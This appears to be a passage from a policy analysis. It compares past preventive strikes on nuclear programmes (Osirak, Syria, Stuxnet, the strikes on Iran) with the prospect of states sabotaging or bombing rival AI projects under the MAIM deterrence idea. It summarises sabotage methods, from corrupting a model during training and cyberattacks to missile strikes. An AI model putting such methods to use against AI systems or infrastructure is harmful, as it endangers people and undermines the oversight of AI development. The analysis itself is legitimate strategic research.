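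Kennedy also had better options. The US Navy controlled the waters around Cuba, so a blockade could begin without anyone firing a shot, and Khrushchev could respond by turning his ships around. The Organization of American States backed the blockade. The two leaders also had something to trade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and his secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

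In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy was enforcing a limit on what the Soviet Union could place abroad, and he never proposed to bomb missile bases on Soviet territory. Even in Cuba, he resisted advisers who wanted an immediate air strike, and he did not retaliate when Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. He had more reason for caution than he realized, because about 42,000 Soviet troops were on the island, several times as many as the CIA believed, and they had short-range nuclear weapons whose warheads the United States had not detected.

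A would have a similar choice if B placed a forbidden system in a small ally overseas, but a blockade would do nothing about the data centre in the provincial city.

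## When have outside states used force to stop a weapons programme?

Since 1942, outside states have attacked nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times, usually during a war that had started for other reasons. The most relevant attacks are those on Iraq, Syria and Iran. Only in Syria does bombing alone seem to have ended a programme.

### How often states attack

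The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting cases of attacks on nuclear programmes after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Their paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers the years 1941 to 2000. They define an attack as a state's use of force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, intended to delay the development of a bomb. They also recorded cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back.

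Their follow-up study examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The earliest was a failed British commando raid on a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research. Only two attacks came in peacetime, both by Israel (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). Governments also dropped several plans less well known than the American ones against China and North Korea. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute (Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*).

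Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2010 study identified three conditions that make a government more likely to attack or to consider attacking: the two states have fought before, the target is highly autocratic, and their foreign policies diverge. A 2020 rerun of the study's data and code reproduced the result for past fighting. This rules out a calculation error in that result, but does not test whether the study used the right cases.

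They found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation held attackers back. This is hard to reconcile with a later chapter in which Fuhrmann himself attributes American restraint over China and North Korea partly to the military consequences, and Indian restraint over Kahuta partly to fear of condemnation. There were so few attacks that the statistics could easily miss a fear that decided individual cases. The study also excluded targets that already had nuclear weapons, so it measured only conventional retaliation.

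If A were the United States and B were China, all three conditions would be present, since the two fought in Korea. But the pattern is based entirely on targets that lacked missiles like China's.

Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* attributes preventive attacks to the beliefs of individual leaders. This fits the American record on China, whose nuclear programme alarmed Kennedy more than it did Johnson. In the bargaining model in *Unfair fights*, preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker than its rival. By that model, a near-equal like B is safer from attack than Iraq was.

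The count depends on how "attack" is defined. Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, includes assassinations, sabotage and cyber weapons, and finds 70 attacks since 1942. Assassination was the most common method. States have evidently been much more willing to use force when they could deny it.

| Case | Target's ability to hit back | Legal justification | Effect on the programme |
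|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Low; Iraq was fighting Iran | Self-defence, which the Security Council rejected | Disputed |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Missiles, but a beaten army | UN mandate to free Kuwait; later strikes disputed | Inspectors dismantled it |
| Iraq, 2003 | Weak army; suspected chemical weapons | Earlier UN resolutions, widely disputed | No programme left to delay |
| Syria, 2007 | Missiles and chemical weapons | None offered | No known rebuilding |
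| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Hackers and allied militias | None; no government admitted it | Probably months; disputed |
| Iran, June 2025 | Hundreds of missiles | Self-defence, disputed | Early estimates of months to two years |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Missiles; control of a vital strait | The nuclear threat, disputed | Unknown |

### The argument over Osirak

Osirak was a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq did not retaliate because it was at war with Iran and had no missile that could reach Israel. Israel claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid but imposed no sanctions. The United States withheld some fighter jets from Israel for about two months.

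Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid barely delayed Saddam Hussein, though Israeli and American politicians have long credited it with keeping the bomb from him. He first considers how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Iraqi scientists expected the reactor to make about 2 kilograms a year, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8, while the CIA's basic estimate was 1. At those rates, making enough for a first bomb would have taken between eight months and five years.

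All of that assumes nobody would have noticed. Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, past French technicians who worked there every day. It would also have used more fuel than research required, which France could have noticed because it supplied the fuel.

Reiter's stronger argument against the Osirak strike is that Iraq expanded its weapons programme afterwards. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and put him to work on a secret weapon. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and scatter their new sites.

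Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the raid on Osirak. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and that Iraq could not overcome the supply and engineering problems of enrichment. It had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had one by then anyway, because its scientists had not yet solved basic problems of bomb design, whichever material they used.

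Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. American investigators came close to this view after the 2003 invasion, concluding that the loss of the reactor compelled Iraq to pursue more secretive enrichment by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

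The effect of the 1981 raid depends largely on whether Saddam was already committed to a bomb. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build one, but the source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, whom other insiders have accused of exaggerating or lying. If there was no such order, the raid turned a vague ambition into a crash programme. Either way, the raid did not permanently stop Iraq's weapons programme. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, but the war over Kuwait intervened.

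### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

The United Nations authorized the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the American-led coalition also bombed Iraq's nuclear sites. Many bombs missed. The planners initially listed two nuclear sites as targets, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

Those inspectors did most of the disarming. The Security Council made Iraq accept them as a condition of the ceasefire, and they found and dismantled the programme despite years of Iraqi obstruction. They could do this because Iraq had just lost a war, and A could not put B in that position.

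The United States twice used force when Iraq defied weapons inspectors. In January 1993 it fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an enrichment plant that had survived the Gulf War largely intact. Fuhrmann judges that the strike significantly set back one of Iraq's enrichment methods. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to degrade its weapons of mass destruction, but they seem to have hit only one plant with any relevance to nuclear work. Inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

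By 2003 George W. Bush's administration believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and still had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors had returned the previous November, and on 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began thirteen days later. The American and British governments argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's original authorization of force. Most other governments on the Council did not accept this.

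Iraq had no such weapons. American investigators found that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The invasion set off a long war that killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 American troops.

The mistake was partly a reaction to an earlier one. American intelligence had missed most of a real Iraqi weapons programme before 1991, so when analysts found little in 2002, they took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding things again. Saddam made this worse by leaving his neighbours unsure what weapons he had, since he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. If A had once caught B hiding a data centre, it could easily reason the same way and take each later year without evidence of a violation as a sign that B had become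 better at hiding.

The United States also invaded a country despite believing that the country could retaliate with chemical weapons against American soldiers, who carried protective suits.

### The Syrian reactor

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush refused, and later wrote that bombing a country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback".

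In September 2007, Israel, acting alone, destroyed a reactor in Syria before it had begun to operate. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate, although he had missiles and chemical weapons that could have reached Israeli cities. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the site. Few governments condemned Israel, which had offered no legal argument for them to reject. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

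There is no public evidence that Syria ever rebuilt the reactor Israel bombed in 2007. Syria might have failed even if it had tried, because everything important to the programme was at one site and depended on a foreign supplier, and civil war broke out in 2011.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted it. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a portable drive. It searched for the controllers that ran the centrifuges, then varied the rotors' speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

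Some American and Israeli officials said the Stuxnet worm had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by years. But Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising, and in 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the worm had little effect and mainly taught Iran to protect its plants. The evidence fits her view better, though production might have risen faster without the worm. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, which is how outside researchers found it in 2010.

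Nobody claimed the operation, so nobody had to defend it in law. Legal experts convened by a NATO-backed centre later agreed that it was a use of force but could not agree that it was an armed attack. Hackers linked to Iran later disrupted American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. These attacks were costly but fell well short of war, and some American officials saw them as retaliation.

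### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that an attack would work. Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden others, and had the engineers to rebuild.

In 2024 Israel and Iran attacked each other's territory directly for the first time, which removed the first obstacle. On 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began bombing nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. The United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about thirty people, and fired others at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. Iranian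 authorities reported more than 1,000 deaths in Iran. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

The Israeli military called its attack on Iran pre-emptive, but The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* notes that the government had not yet given a clear legal justification. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Iran had no nuclear weapon, so both arguments relied on a broad definition of an imminent threat.

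The attack on Iran also broke an older pattern. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011), Braut-Hegghammer observed that governments had aimed such attacks at programmes in their early stages, not at states close to a weapon. Iran was much closer to a weapon than Iraq or Syria had been. It had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% purity, a short step from the 90% typical of weapons and potentially enough for ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

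A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon put it at one to two years. These figures estimate how long Iran would need to rebuild its plants. They are of little use for judging what Iran could do at a smaller secret site with the uranium it already had.

### The 2026 war and the missing uranium

On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, or determine the size or location of its stockpile, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Talks between the United States and Iran had just ended without a deal, though the mediator reported progress. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and its nuclear programme was among their stated reasons. The war was illegal under the strict reading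 of self-defence.

Little is known about what the war did to the programme. The agency's next report recorded few changes, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, but inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025 and could hardly have seen any changes. Pandey (2026) reported in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* that in June Grossi, the agency's director general, expected inspectors to return under an interim memorandum between Washington and Tehran. In July he still believed the uranium was at Iran's nuclear sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026).

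By November he was less sure, and told reporters that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, an Arabic account of his press conference. Inspectors had been unable to track the uranium for about eighteen months. The 440.9-kilogram figure is an estimate from June 2025, as Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* notes, and nobody has verified it since.

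Iran may also have a plant that no inspector has seen. On 12 June 2025, it told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it holds any uranium, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026). Diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels where satellites have photographed vehicles moving.

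No one outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it could install there, either. Part of the uncertainty predates the bombing, because Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022 and the IAEA (2025) considered its record of centrifuge production impossible to restore.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Iran lets inspectors into the Bushehr power plant but refuses access to the bombed sites until its conditions are met and the war is permanently over. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the agency probably wanted to visit those sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Inspectors who visited a rival state's data centre after a foreign strike would meet the same suspicion.

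Iran also retaliated by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Tehran's terms for reopening it include the lifting of sanctions and the release of frozen Iranian money.

### Targets with nuclear weapons

The closest case to an attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor. Fuhrmann cites this against the claim that such attacks are hard to imagine. But the missiles landed nowhere near the reactor, and Israel stayed out of the war at Washington's urging. Iraq was also already under heavy bombing and had little left to lose, whereas A would be starting a war in peacetime.

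Horschig's list also includes cyberattacks on American national laboratories in 2022. In the publicly reported campaign, hackers tried to steal scientists' passwords, which is closer to spying than to sabotage.

Attackers have nonetheless accepted more retaliation over time. Israel expected almost none from Iraq in 1981, but in 2025 it knew that Iranian missiles would hit its cities. This makes A's threat somewhat more believable than the older cases suggest. It doesn't show that A would risk being hit by nuclear missiles. The United States was cautious about attacking China and North Korea even though neither yet had a proven bomb.

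B's AI programme also differs from the ones that bombing stopped or slowed. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that attacks delayed programmes only modestly, and did so when the attacker struck long before any threat was imminent. The law gives the least support to attacks at that stage. Syria had one unfinished building and a foreign supplier, while B has a working system, its own engineers and weights it can copy in an afternoon. Braut-Hegghammer expected attacks on programmes at such an advanced stage to speed them up.

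## Would states sabotage or strike a rival's AI systems?

The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran hit countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that nuclear-armed powers will threaten each other's AI projects too, and that the threat could keep all of them from racing to superintelligence. Secret sabotage between such powers is plausible, since they already break into each other's networks. A missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States is much less likely. Research at RAND, an American think tank that often works for the Pentagon, suggests that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one.

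### The MAIM argument

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have been destroyed in return if it had launched a nuclear attack.

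Those who expect sabotage start from the claim that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival controls it. A government that controlled one might develop weapons good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and other governments could not rely on its promise to hold back. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If nobody controls the system, it endangers everybody, including the developer's allies. Both dangers are greatest during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months might then become too large to close.

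They also claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and too hot to hide underground easily. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and only a few companies can make the chips. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but would fall behind its competitors while doing so.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a government threatened by a rival's AI project will interfere with it. The government would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes. In their view, a developer that expects this interference should hold back.

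The argument depends mostly on the claim about danger. In the earlier example, A saw a 10% chance of a loss of 100 and could accept at most a 2% risk of war. Suppose A instead believes that B's AI has a 50% chance of causing it a loss of 200, as much as it would lose in the war itself. An attack with even odds of preventing this averts an expected loss of 50, so A could accept an added risk of war of almost 25%. A government that shares Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's beliefs about superintelligence may reasonably take risks that would look reckless to anyone who doesn't.

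The argument does not depend on a treaty, since A would have a motive to sabotage B's research system even if the two had never signed one. The MIRI draft lets a state attack AI hardware when it has credible evidence of a violation, but under MAIM a bid for dominance is reason enough. This is self-help, in which each state protects itself whether or not anyone has broken a rule. An agreement could still be useful to A, because B would then know in advance which systems A will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and think that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

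Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing how states will behave, not calling for attacks. But they also want governments to maintain the arrangement. States would tell each other which projects alarm them and which responses to expect. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening their projects so heavily that only missiles could stop them.

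### Losing the project is a mild penalty

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens an attacker with destruction, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens a developer only with the loss of its project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the nuclear case, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction the enemy inflicts if the strike fails, and I is the up-front cost. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, an up-front cost of 1 and destruction of 200, the prize must be worth more than 202. Doubling the destruction to 400 raises that threshold to 402.

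A developer facing sabotage has an easier decision. If its project costs C and sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worthwhile whenever the prize is worth more than C/(1 − s). Even if sabotage works nine times out of ten, the prize only has to be worth more than ten times the project's cost, and superintelligence would presumably be worth far more than that.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this objection without using algebra. They argued that a country that voluntarily stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged by a rival, since both lose the programme. Iklé made the same objection to penalties that only restore the balance.

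Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. They argue that such a state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened the riskiest ones most severely, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defence of a smaller claim. Rivals who keep damaging each other's laboratories may well slow AI down, but that is quite different from the standoff the name suggests, in which fear of an attack is enough and nobody carries one out.

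They also argue that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it. That is true if developers generally expect sabotage. But if a training run fails and the developer's engineers blame a software bug, the developer learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate.

### Seeing a recursion from outside

A government has to know that a rival is close to superintelligence before it can decide to interfere. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much, and satellites can't detect it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in jumps too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. At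 least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models, some at several sites.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI project could be disastrous. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. It might also make the opposite mistake and miss a real breakthrough. Each government would know that the other feared a surprise, so each might attack early in case the other was about to.

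Spying would help, but an agent who can see a laboratory's progress can probably also steal its work, and the laboratory's government cannot tell which he came to do. Both sides would also have reason to spread false information about their progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. The first answer is fair, but the second assumes that rivals can recognise a recursion, which looks much like any other use of a finished model from outside. Spies inside the laboratory might recognise it, as long as security there stays poor.

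### Vague limits and short delays

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), compare MAIM with MAD and find that MAIM lacks most of MAD's useful features. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, its target can see it coming and knows who fired, and retaliation would almost certainly get through. AI research has no comparable moment, because a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

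In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the intelligence recursion as a usable limit and argue that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no country has tested the threshold by shutting down the American power grid. If verbal warnings fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a developer that it has gone too far.

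Ambiguity clearly can deter, but the power grid is an easy case because everyone would notice if it failed, and nobody could call that ordinary business. Recursive self-improvement could begin gradually in a laboratory that already uses a lot of AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think its early stages are arguably visible now, because AI agents do so much of the programming at AI companies (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). There is no public sign that any government has sabotaged a rival laboratory in response.

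An attack might also achieve little because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The earlier forecasts put China's chips at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2026, with 1.3 million more in 2027. If an attack destroyed half of the 1.7 million, China could replace them in roughly eight months at that rate, or roughly sixteen counting only the half of the new capacity that it was not renting abroad. A war that cut off imports would lengthen the delay. But the government could also take surviving chips from ordinary businesses and give them to its best laboratory, which might then lose very little time.

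More drastic methods would work better. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the options in order of severity, from cyberattacks and hiring criminals to cut cables, through assassinating researchers and firing conventional missiles, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. The explosions could set AI back by years, but they would be an act of nuclear war, which almost any government would want to avoid more than it wanted to stop a rival's AI.

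A developer can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and keep rivals uncertain about its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear limits. If Washington adopted it, a Chinese threat to attack would be much less credible.

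Delaney later estimated how likely the whole sequence is, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

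The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases the Americans would move their projects underground, but in others they would retaliate. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and he treats the three steps as largely independent. Even so, the 17% is large compared with the 25% that some may find attractive.

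### Self-defence or coercion?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt the threat's usefulness and also object to it as "unilateral and coercive". They worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing the others, and that its rivals are defending themselves when they sabotage the attempt. They even think that pursuing such dominance can count as an act of war.

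This argument is legally weak, since running a dangerous AI system at home is almost certainly not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change once officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but any state can make the same argument. Two rivals can each call the other's project a bid for dominance and their own a precaution, and neither has agreed to a rule that would settle the dispute.

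A government that bombs a rival's laboratory for fear of losing control of AI will convince few people that safety was the reason if it is running the same kind of system at home. Delaney expects that China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, and that Washington would find a joint slowdown easier to accept.

MAIM could also become more dangerous as security improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A government that discovered a recursion would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to avoid this by discouraging heavy protection, but a laboratory has good reasons to protect itself against criminals and ordinary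 spies, and the same protections keep out saboteurs.

A world without MAIM would not necessarily be calmer. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will be tempted to attack anyway, and that it is better for them to warn each other first. They also admit that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default that is probably safer than an international arms race, though a state could still build an AI that nobody controls.

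### The leader is likelier to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, two other RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), study when a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They set aside whether AGI is coming and ask how it would affect international politics. The pressure to attack depends on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the version RAND published. The last column applies them to A and B.

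| Variable | An attack is more likely if | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI brings rapid growth and a lasting military advantage | Uncertain; B's system speeds up its AI research |
| How well an attack would work | AI depends on a few vulnerable sites | Poorly; B can run a copy elsewhere |
| What an attack would cost | The attacker expects to avoid a general war | Very high; B has nuclear weapons |
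| How inevitable conflict seems | The rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Less so while most of the agreement holds |

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But an attack seemed relatively more likely when a state wanted to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wanted to prevent one. The RAND version of their analysis, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same result.

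Most writers on MAIM have the reverse case in mind, in which China is behind and attacks the United States. The result is plausible. Before AGI exists, a government would have to risk war on the basis of a forecast. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an apparently harmless activity, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do. It might also have used it to improve its cyberweapons and defences, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation less frightening.

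A state that is behind therefore makes less believable threats than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suppose, and it may be in more danger as it catches up. It could try to steal the leader's model instead of attacking. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap. The trailing state also has reason to hide its best project and distrust treaties. If the leader offers to ban new systems above a certain level, the trailing state may suspect that the ban is meant to protect the leader's monopoly.

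Other governments would have the same suspicion of A if it enforced an agreement while it was ahead, because bombing B's data centre would look much the same whether A was punishing a breach or protecting its lead. They would be more likely to believe A if its own systems stayed within the limits and inspectors could confirm this.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are better prepared for it but, according to Burdette and Demelash, also more likely to attack. Supporters of an AI treaty face a similar problem, because they too need leaders to take advanced AI seriously. The effect probably depends on which danger leaders have in mind. Two governments that fear losing control of AI have a common interest in stopping, but fear of each other's dominance mainly gives them a reason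 to strike.

RAND's suggested remedy conflicts with MAIM. If advanced AI depends on huge data centres, Burdette and Demelash would spread them out, harden them and build spares, so that an attack would not be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so that rivals can stop a dangerous one with mild methods. Either policy might work if states followed it consistently. The worst result would probably be data centres that hackers could no longer damage but missiles still could.

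Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions. They think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could plainly see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. Delaney adds that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish once a war over the island had begun.

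### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war with Iran has shown that data centres can become targets. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a third site in Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then published a target list naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

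The strikes support the claim that data centres are vulnerable. Iran hit three of them with drones while under heavy bombardment. The buildings were large, immobile and just across the Gulf from Iran. Data centres in the interior of China or the United States are much farther from an enemy's launchers, although cruise missiles or saboteurs with drones might still reach them.

The strikes are very weak evidence of whether a state would use force to uphold a safety rule. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun. *Data Center Warfare* (Kollars, 2026) reports that the same campaign also hit American military bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. Iran was not trying to stop a particular AI system, and no agreement limited what Amazon could run in the data centres. Iran also had less to fear from escalation than A would, since American and Israeli aircraft were already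 bombing it and neither host country had nuclear weapons.

A data centre's location may matter most to a future saboteur. American companies run many data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere. Attacking one of these sites would probably carry a lower risk of nuclear war because it would not hit the rival's own territory, but it would draw in the host country. It would not affect a system that runs at home, as B's does.

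### Stokes's proposal and the Chinese reaction

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes nine recommendations. One is that Washington use a simulated crisis to work out at what point and how it would try to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also wants AGI on the agenda of talks with China. The report is more cautious than the headlines about it in late summer 2026, when news sites reported that Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wanted to bomb Chinese data centres.

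TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's advice that a country that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His final option is missiles and bombs, which he says would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

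Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make the United States or China dominant, the belief that would best justify such an attack. He thinks the country that had it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. If he is right, Washington would usually have time to respond in other ways.

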